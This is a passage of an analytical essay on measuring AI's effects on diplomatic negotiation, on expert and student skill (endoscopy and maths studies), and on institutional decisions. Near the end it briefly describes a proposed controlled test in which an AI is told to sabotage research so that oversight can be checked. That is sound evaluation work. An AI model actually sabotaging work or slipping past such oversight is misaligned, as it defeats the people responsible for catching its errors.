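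The two sides failed to agree in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Sellers' messages became less angry, fearful or sad after the AI intervened. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for human mediators. When the two sides cared most about different things, so that both could gain from a trade, the AI seemed to help them find better deals than human mediators did, but this result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

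Both kinds of mediator could see which issues mattered most to each side. Governments often hide their priorities from each other, and they might hide them from a mediator too.

Each side may also bring its own AI. In Zhu, Thain and colleagues' *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. In each game, players could use an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on their plans, or a delegate that moved for them. The researchers measured each group's joint gain as a share of the maximum possible. Groups without AI had averaged about 54% in an earlier study.

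| AI available | Change in group's score | p-value after correction | Share of players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 points | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 0.10 | 19% |

Of the three kinds of AI tested (an adviser, a coach and a delegate), only the delegate may have helped, and its effect was not statistically significant after a correction for testing all three. Zhu and colleagues think that players lost the benefit of the adviser's and coach's good suggestions by changing or ignoring them, but their data only partly support this. Accepted offers made with AI help created about as much joint gain in games with an adviser as in games with a delegate. The offers that people made by themselves differed more, and were better in games with delegates. Perhaps players learned from the delegates' offers.

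Time pressure may also have discouraged people from using the adviser, because each turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond. If the result holds up, it is inconvenient for diplomacy, because a foreign ministry would probably insist on an adviser it can overrule, and that version had the smallest effect.

### Why states are different

People in the Habermas Machine experiments gave up almost nothing by agreeing. Someone who came to support easier entry for asylum seekers, for example, did not have to house any of them. A government that signs an international agreement may have to raise taxes, close factories or give up weapons, and trust the other signatories to do the same.

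The Habermas Machine also depends on participants being prepared to contribute in good faith, as Tessler and colleagues say, but governments have reasons to misstate their opinions. The system's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. That seems fair to sincere dissenters, but a government that knew about this weighting could exaggerate its objections to pull the text in its direction.

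A diplomat speaks for other people, so she may be unable to accept a compromise she finds convincing because her parliament would reject it. Even after everyone has signed, each country may do better by breaking the agreement while the others keep it.

An AI mediator could still help where governments have overlooked a deal that would benefit them all. Trade-offs between issues are a promising place to look, because the AI in Hale and Gratch's experiment suggested them much more often than people did.

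### Counting treaties and timing negotiations

The number of treaties is the easiest measure of diplomatic success to collect, but probably the least informative. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that more than 250,000 treaties exist. If AI made drafting easier, governments might sign more treaties without cooperating more. They could also raise the count by splitting one agreement into several.

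The speed of agreement matters more, because some problems get worse while governments talk. But negotiators can often finish sooner by removing any clause that someone objects to, and an AI trained to find wording that everyone will endorse might be very good at this. Poirier and Hoffman found some evidence that treaties have less effect when more countries negotiate them, and suggest that negotiators may weaken the text to accommodate everyone. Anyone who credits AI with speeding up a negotiation should therefore check that the final text still demands as much of governments.

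### High compliance with undemanding treaties

Compliance looks like a better measure because it reflects what countries do after they sign. By the early 1990s, several political scientists had observed that states generally keep their treaties even though punishment is rare. They concluded that enforcement matters little and that most violations result from unclear wording, a lack of means or changed circumstances.

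Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% did any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, and finds about the same number in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music.

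Governments choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose ten countries each emit 100 units of a pollutant and would each cut this to 95 without a treaty. A treaty requiring each country to cut to 95 would have no depth, even if all ten complied.

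| | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per country | 95 | 70 |
| Countries that comply | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average emissions, if the others stay at 95 | 95 | 80 |
| Reduction due to the treaty | 0 | 15 |

The shallow treaty has perfect compliance and achieves nothing. Four countries break the deep one, which still cuts pollution considerably.

Downs and colleagues use a mathematical model to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. Both gain, but each would gain more by cheating, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal as the promised cuts get deeper. Each country deters the other by threatening to suspend the agreement for long enough to wipe out the gains from cheating. In their example, a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a permanent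 one cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

Some of the evidence comes from arms control. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons largely froze missile launchers at existing levels, and its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and Japan broke it systematically and often in secret. In trade, governments accepted deeper commitments in the 1990s while making it much harder to block penalties for breaking the rules.

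One case on the other side is the START treaty, which cut the strategic missiles and bombers it covered by about 30% and warheads by 40%, with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union's collapse may have made those cuts likely anyway. They may be right, but this kind of reply makes their theory hard to disprove, because almost any deep treaty that succeeds without enforcement can be reclassified as shallow.

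They also considered the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, to be shallow, because most of the early cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. Governments later tightened the Protocol several times and eliminated nearly all the chemicals it covers. A treaty that requires little at first can therefore lead to one that requires much more, and a measure of its depth at signing would miss this.

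An AI mediator that looks for promises every government will keep could raise compliance by making treaties shallower, so an evaluator should report compliance and depth together.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A treaty's effect on the problem it addresses is the measure closest to what people want from diplomacy. Hoffman led a 2022 review of the evidence, which he describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of them, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to combine their results.

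Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. The review found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. Countries might also record abuses more carefully after they join, just as well-prepared countries recorded more of their COVID-19 deaths.

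The review's evidence does not show that most treaties are useless. Its 53 treaties are a tiny share of the total, and researchers may have picked them because data were available. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties lack rigorous studies. Success is also hard to measure in some fields, since a security treaty that prevents a war leaves no event to count.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted. Transparency and oversight showed no such association. This is somewhat discouraging for Carlsmith and Qureshi's hope that AI will help states verify each other's promises. If nobody responds to a violation, detecting it sooner changes little. However, reliable verification might make governments willing to sign deeper treaties, and studies of existing treaties would not show this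 benefit.

Evaluators can estimate a treaty's effect by projecting the earlier trend forward, as if there had been no treaty, and comparing the projection with what followed. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* does this for global cigarette consumption. The result can also depend on the starting date. In Hoffman's review, effects were largest when measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date it came into force. He interprets this as evidence that treaties work mainly through the social pressure of negotiating and signing them. If so, evaluators who measure only from the date a treaty comes into force may miss most of its effect.

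### AI at real negotiations

Haberler's *COP31'de katılımcılar için yapay zeka destekli AskUNFCCC asistanı kullanıma sunuldu* (2026) reports that the UN's climate change body released an improved version of its AI assistant, AskUNFCCC, for participants in COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026. Participants could use it to find official documents and meeting schedules faster. This may be a real help to a small country that sends only a few people, but it is a productivity gain and does not show that the talks went any better.

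Three days before that report, Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026) described negotiators as deadlocked on finance, fossil fuels and adaptation, even as countries launched new AI initiatives. The deadlock does not show that the assistant failed, because a tool for finding documents is unlikely to resolve a dispute over who should pay.

If a later conference with a better assistant produced a much stronger agreement, it would still be very hard to tell whether AI had contributed, because an election in one large country or a fall in the price of solar power could easily matter more. Climate conferences happen about once a year, and each one continues the arguments of the last, so a decade of them would give an evaluator only about ten closely related outcomes. Governments that use AI to prepare their positions also have good reasons to keep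 quiet about it.

AI could even make agreements less likely, because each side may use it to bargain harder for a better deal. Suppose one government would pay up to 60 million dollars to end a dispute and the other would accept as little as 50 million. Any payment in between would leave both better off. But if the first government's AI advises it to offer no more than 52 million and the second's advises it to hold out for 58 million, the talks may fail.

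The experiment with coloured chips gives some reason for optimism. Zhu and colleagues found that the AI delegates did not exploit players acting without help, who gained about 22% more when delegates were in the game. But the AI's behaviour may depend heavily on its instructions. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the prompt was enough to turn AI negotiators from cooperative to adversarial. *TradeWar* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated trade talks, warns that people could misuse better bargaining methods in real diplomacy.

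### A test with experienced diplomats

Diplomats often train in mock negotiations, and organisers could turn these exercises into an experiment. They would randomly assign groups to work without AI, with a private AI adviser for each delegation, or with one AI mediator that all delegations share. Comparing the last two would help show whether AI does more good as a shared mediator than as a separate adviser to each side.

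Each delegation would receive secret instructions that assign points to every possible term. The organisers could then calculate the best possible joint score and see how close each group came, as Zhu and colleagues did. The organisers could also measure the depth of an agreement by comparing what each delegation promised with what it would have done without a deal. After signing, the exercise should continue for several rounds in which delegations can keep their promises or secretly break them.

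Some of the exercises should be designed so that no possible deal benefits everyone. If groups with AI still signed more agreements in these exercises than groups without it, the AI would be pushing them to agree for the sake of agreeing.

Córdova and colleagues needed 46 groups in each version of their experiment to detect a 24-point improvement. The same numbers here would require 138 sessions. Forty-six groups of four diplomats could fill them if each group played three different exercises, one in each version and in random order. Several training academies could probably recruit the 184 diplomats over a few years. The improvement might be smaller than 24 points, though, because experienced negotiators may already know how to draw out information and find trade-offs. The experienced adjudicators in Colorado, for instance, gained little on average from their AI tool.

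Having AI agents play the diplomats could give badly misleading results, though it would be much cheaper. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 real discussion groups. The agents reached full agreement far more often than the people had, by 34 to 44 percentage points after corrections for differences in who took part. Agreement among the agents also did not indicate whether they were right.

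Even real diplomats would know that the simulation was not a real negotiation. The organisers could add pressure by having another team play the ministers at home, who must approve any deal and can punish a negotiator for conceding too much. A later trial could offer AI analysts to randomly chosen small delegations at a real climate conference, then count how many of their proposals reached the final text. This would show whether AI gives small countries more influence, but not whether it improves the agreement, which could end up weaker if AI helped every delegation defend its position.

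## What happens to human skill when the AI is taken away

A diplomat who negotiates better with an AI adviser may negotiate worse without it than she did before she started using it. Most of the trials described so far could not detect this, because they measured people while they had the AI. A withdrawal test can, because it measures people with the AI switched off.

In these tests, students who let a chatbot do their exercises fairly consistently learn less. The evidence that AI erodes experts' existing skills is much weaker. It comes mainly from one study of Polish doctors, and a later trial in Norway did not find the same loss.

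### Polish endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

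| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall.

In the last two rows, AI's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. Compared with work done without it in the same three months, AI appears to raise detection by about 3 points. But doctors found adenomas slightly more often before AI was introduced than they later did with it, though this difference could be due to chance. If AI makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, trials that compare AI days with other days will exaggerate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suspect this happened in earlier trials.

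The clinics also became busier in the same months. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so they took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Detection also fell most in the clinics that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The study had no comparison clinics that never received the AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

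Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the AI on other days and could have got into the habit of waiting for its marks. A doctor could probably break that habit faster than she could relearn a skill.

### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

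| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's detection differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the figure was 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though the two studies counted different growths.

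Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. The experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The less experienced doctors did benefit from it, but their first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

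Other studies are mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring, but ordinary learning over three years could also explain it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better examinations later, but studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a literature review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study.

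So a large and lasting loss of skill among experts seems unlikely after a few months of AI use. None of these studies provides much evidence about doctors who have used AI for ten years.

### Students who practise with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of how students perform when AI is taken away. The test took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly a thousand students in about fifty maths classes. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

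The classes differed only in the practice period. Some students had their books and notes. Others had a chatbot built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor version, which held the teachers' correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers. Adding the estimated effects to the control group's averages gives these scores:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
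|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor version | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version avoided almost all of this harm, but its users learned no more than students with books, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. The tutor differed from the chatbot in both its hints and its use of correct solutions, so the experiment can't show which of these reduced the harm.

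The researchers concluded that the harm came mainly from students asking the chatbot for answers instead of working them out. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, they asked the chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. But its errors on a practice problem did little to explain how students did on the matching exam problem. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

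Later studies found similar effects. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had adults solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then took it away without warning. In the first experiment, AI users solved 57% of the final problems and the control group solved 74%. This gap was probably inflated, because the researchers excluded people who did badly in the first part, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

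The loss in the second experiment was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups, although their scores before the experiment were similar. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so some of the loss may have been a temporary drop in effort.

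Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, analyzed 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. The fall in entrance exam scores took about two years to reach its full size. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

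These pupils chose for themselves whether to use AI. The estimates are reliable only if users' scores would otherwise have followed the same path as those of pupils who never started, but a pupil may turn to AI because he is already losing interest in school. A real effect is likely because the results agree with those of the Turkish experiment, but I would not put much weight on its estimated size.

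These studies mostly concern skills that people failed to gain, while the endoscopy studies concern skills that doctors already had. An institution could therefore pass a withdrawal test for years because its senior staff learned their work before AI. A ministry should also test its junior analysts, who may never have learned to check a statistic themselves.

### More informative advice and worse decisions

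AI can also worsen decisions while it is still available. In an earlier example, an official skipped a useful inspection because she already had fairly good advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (September 2026) shows that something similar can happen even when the advice is never wrong.

That official could buy only one inspection, at a fixed price and accuracy. The paper's model lets people buy any amount of information, at a cost that depends on how much it reduces their uncertainty. Under this assumption, advice cannot make decisions worse on average when there are only two possible states of the world, but it can when there are three.

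In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whom to treat. Of every 100 patients, 30 are mildly ill, 60 have a condition that makes the treatment dangerous, and 10 are severely ill. Treatment scores 1 point for a mildly ill patient, 3 for a severely ill one and −3 for a patient it endangers. Leaving someone untreated scores 0, so a doctor who knew every diagnosis would score 60.

Without AI, the doctor orders some tests. Her decisions score 36 points and the tests count as 24 points against her, so her net score is 12.

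Now an AI identifies every severe patient without error. The doctor treats those ten and scores 30. Of the remaining 90, only the 30 mild patients could benefit, by one point each. Testing to find them all would lose her about 57 points to gain 30, and less thorough testing isn't worthwhile either. She stops testing and leaves all 90 untreated. Her decisions now score 30 instead of 36, but she is better off because she loses no points to testing.

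The paper also proves that whenever harmful advice like this exists, making advice steadily more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it. In the doctor's case, the scores would be:

| What the AI tells her | Score per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 |
| Whether the patient is severely ill, for a random half of patients | 33 |
| Whether the patient is severely ill, for everyone | 30 |
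| The full diagnosis for a random half, and whether the rest are severely ill | 45 |
| The full diagnosis for everyone | 60 |

This shows that harm is possible, but not how often it occurs. The doctor is perfectly rational, so training her to trust the AI less would not solve the problem. A hospital could instead pay for the tests or require them in some cases.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a related result for workers who can hand a whole task to AI. In their example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors may still hand over the task, because it saves her effort and her employer loses more from a failure than she does. If she caught every error and redid those tasks herself, about 91% of tasks would succeed. Her ability to spot errors therefore largely determines whether AI improves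 or worsens her work. If years of AI use weakened that ability, quality could fall even while the AI remained available.

### Counting AI's role in high-stakes decisions

Measures of use cannot detect these effects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of the more careful measures, a survey of how AI companies make important decisions, such as whether to start training a new model, how to divide computing power between teams and when to release a system.

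For each decision, staff would record whether AI had suggested the options, supplied analysis, drafted the documents, made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, or raised a concern that changed the outcome. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. This information is valuable because the argument from unforced errors is partly about these decisions. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the survey "does not capture decision quality", and that staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

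Suppose a company makes 40 such decisions a year, and the number in which it adopts an AI recommendation largely unchanged rises from 4 to 24. The numbers are invented, but any of these results would be possible:

| What happened | Sound decisions before | Sound decisions after |
|---|---|---|
| The AI noticed risks that staff had missed | 28 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| The AI recommended what staff would have chosen anyway | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
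| Staff stopped running their own checks | 28 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The survey would record the same increase in adopted recommendations each time. Its question about concerns that changed a decision comes closest to measuring a benefit, because it at least identifies decisions the AI affected, but somebody would still have to judge whether those decisions improved.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking defects in a sample of AI-produced work, including whether a person reviewed the work and whether anyone found the defect before the company used it. It would be a clear warning if AI's role in decisions grew while more defects escaped review. A low defect count would be less reassuring, because reviewers who could no longer find defects would report few of them.

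### Many institutions making the same mistake

So far the harm has been to one person or office at a time. If many institutions rely on the same model, they may all fail together, and their individual records would not reveal the danger. If ten health agencies each use an AI that misses one outbreak in 20, and the misses are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss a given outbreak is about one in ten trillion. If all ten run the same model on the same news reports, the chance could be as high as one in 20. In both cases, each agency's own record shows that it catches 95% of outbreaks.

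People don't reliably correct the model. Wrong suggestions cut the Los Angeles caseworkers' accuracy by about two-thirds, even on easy questions. If three offices each have a 75% chance of getting an easy question right and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If all three see the same wrong suggestion and each one's chance falls to 25%, a majority will be right only about 16% of the time. Asking a second office would then usually confirm the mistake.

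Agreement between AI systems isn't much reassurance either, since agreement among the agents in Shao's experiment did not indicate that they were right. Neither experiment measured errors across real institutions, so the size of this risk is still very uncertain. Using models from different companies should reduce the risk, but only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

Governments could measure how often offices get the same cases wrong by giving several offices the same test cases. If two offices each get 20% wrong and their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on about 4% of the cases. If both were wrong on 12%, their errors would be related, but not necessarily because of AI, since some cases are hard for everyone. A fairer test would compare pairs of offices that use the same model with pairs that use different ones.

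### The case for depending on AI

People depend on many tools and usually do better for it. Hardly anyone thinks engineers should spend years learning to match a calculator by hand. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to doctors. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to other parts, such as inspecting areas of the bowel that are hard to see. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to keep the skills it needs for when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say their own study offers hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

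An office can be much better off depending on AI, even if its staff lose some skill. The permit office in the earlier example made 70% of its decisions soundly before AI, 78% with it and 62% after losing it. The AI would have to be unavailable half the time before the average fell back to 70%. An outage of four working days a year would lower the average only from 78% to about 77.7%. Keeping every official fully trained for those four days would probably be a waste of money, especially if the office could switch to another model or postpone its decisions.

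But this assumes that outages come at ordinary times. A cyberattack could both disable a government's AI and create the emergency in which officials most need it. A backup also helps only if somebody realises that the main system has failed. People notice an outage, but they can easily miss a plausible wrong answer, which calculators almost never give. Bastani and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator advised pilots to limit their use even of autopilot, a mature and reliable tool, so that they would keep their skills.

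Dependence on AI is hardest to defend in decisions about AI itself. An official who must judge whether a new system is safe can't rely only on that system's own assessment, and other models may share its faults. Some people will need to be able to assess the evidence without AI, even if they seldom do so.

### Telling useful dependence from fragile dependence

Useful and fragile dependence can look the same on a normal working day. These observations would help to separate them:

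| What to observe | Useful dependence | Fragile dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Work during an outage | Slower, but important decisions stay sound or can wait | Quality falls below its level before AI, with no working backup |
| Serious errors planted in the AI's output | Staff catch most of them | Staff approve most of them |
| Checks after the AI gives advice | Continue where a mistake would be costly | Stop even there |
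| Recovery after the AI is removed | Skill returns with some practice | Too few people ever had the skill |
| Mistakes across institutions | Mostly different | Often the same |

Real outages are useful evidence but hard to interpret, because staff may postpone difficult cases until the AI returns. Planned outages are better evidence. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. An agency could choose the days at random and tell staff only that morning, so they could not prepare. For work where mistakes could hurt someone, it should test staff on old cases with known answers instead.

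An evaluator can test whether people notice when the AI is wrong by planting a few serious mistakes in its drafts, counting how many the staff catch, and correcting the rest before anyone acts on them. She should plant the same mistakes in drafts that staff believe a colleague wrote. Staff who caught 80% of the colleague's mistakes but only 40% of the AI's would be trusting the AI too much, while staff who caught 40% of both would have a more general problem with checking. The Colorado trial of unemployment claims found little sign of over-reliance, but it did not include this test.

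Chan and colleagues suggest a tougher version for AI companies, in which an AI is told to sabotage research in a controlled setting and the company measures how often its oversight catches the attempt. A good result would show that the company can detect the kinds of sabotage it thought to test.

A withdrawal test also needs a baseline from before the AI arrived, and the Polish study's baseline covered only three months. Ideally, offices would receive the AI at different times, in random order, and staff in all of them would take the same unaided test at the start and every year afterwards. Staff who have never worked with AI will become harder to find, so agencies that have not yet adopted it should record how well their people perform now.
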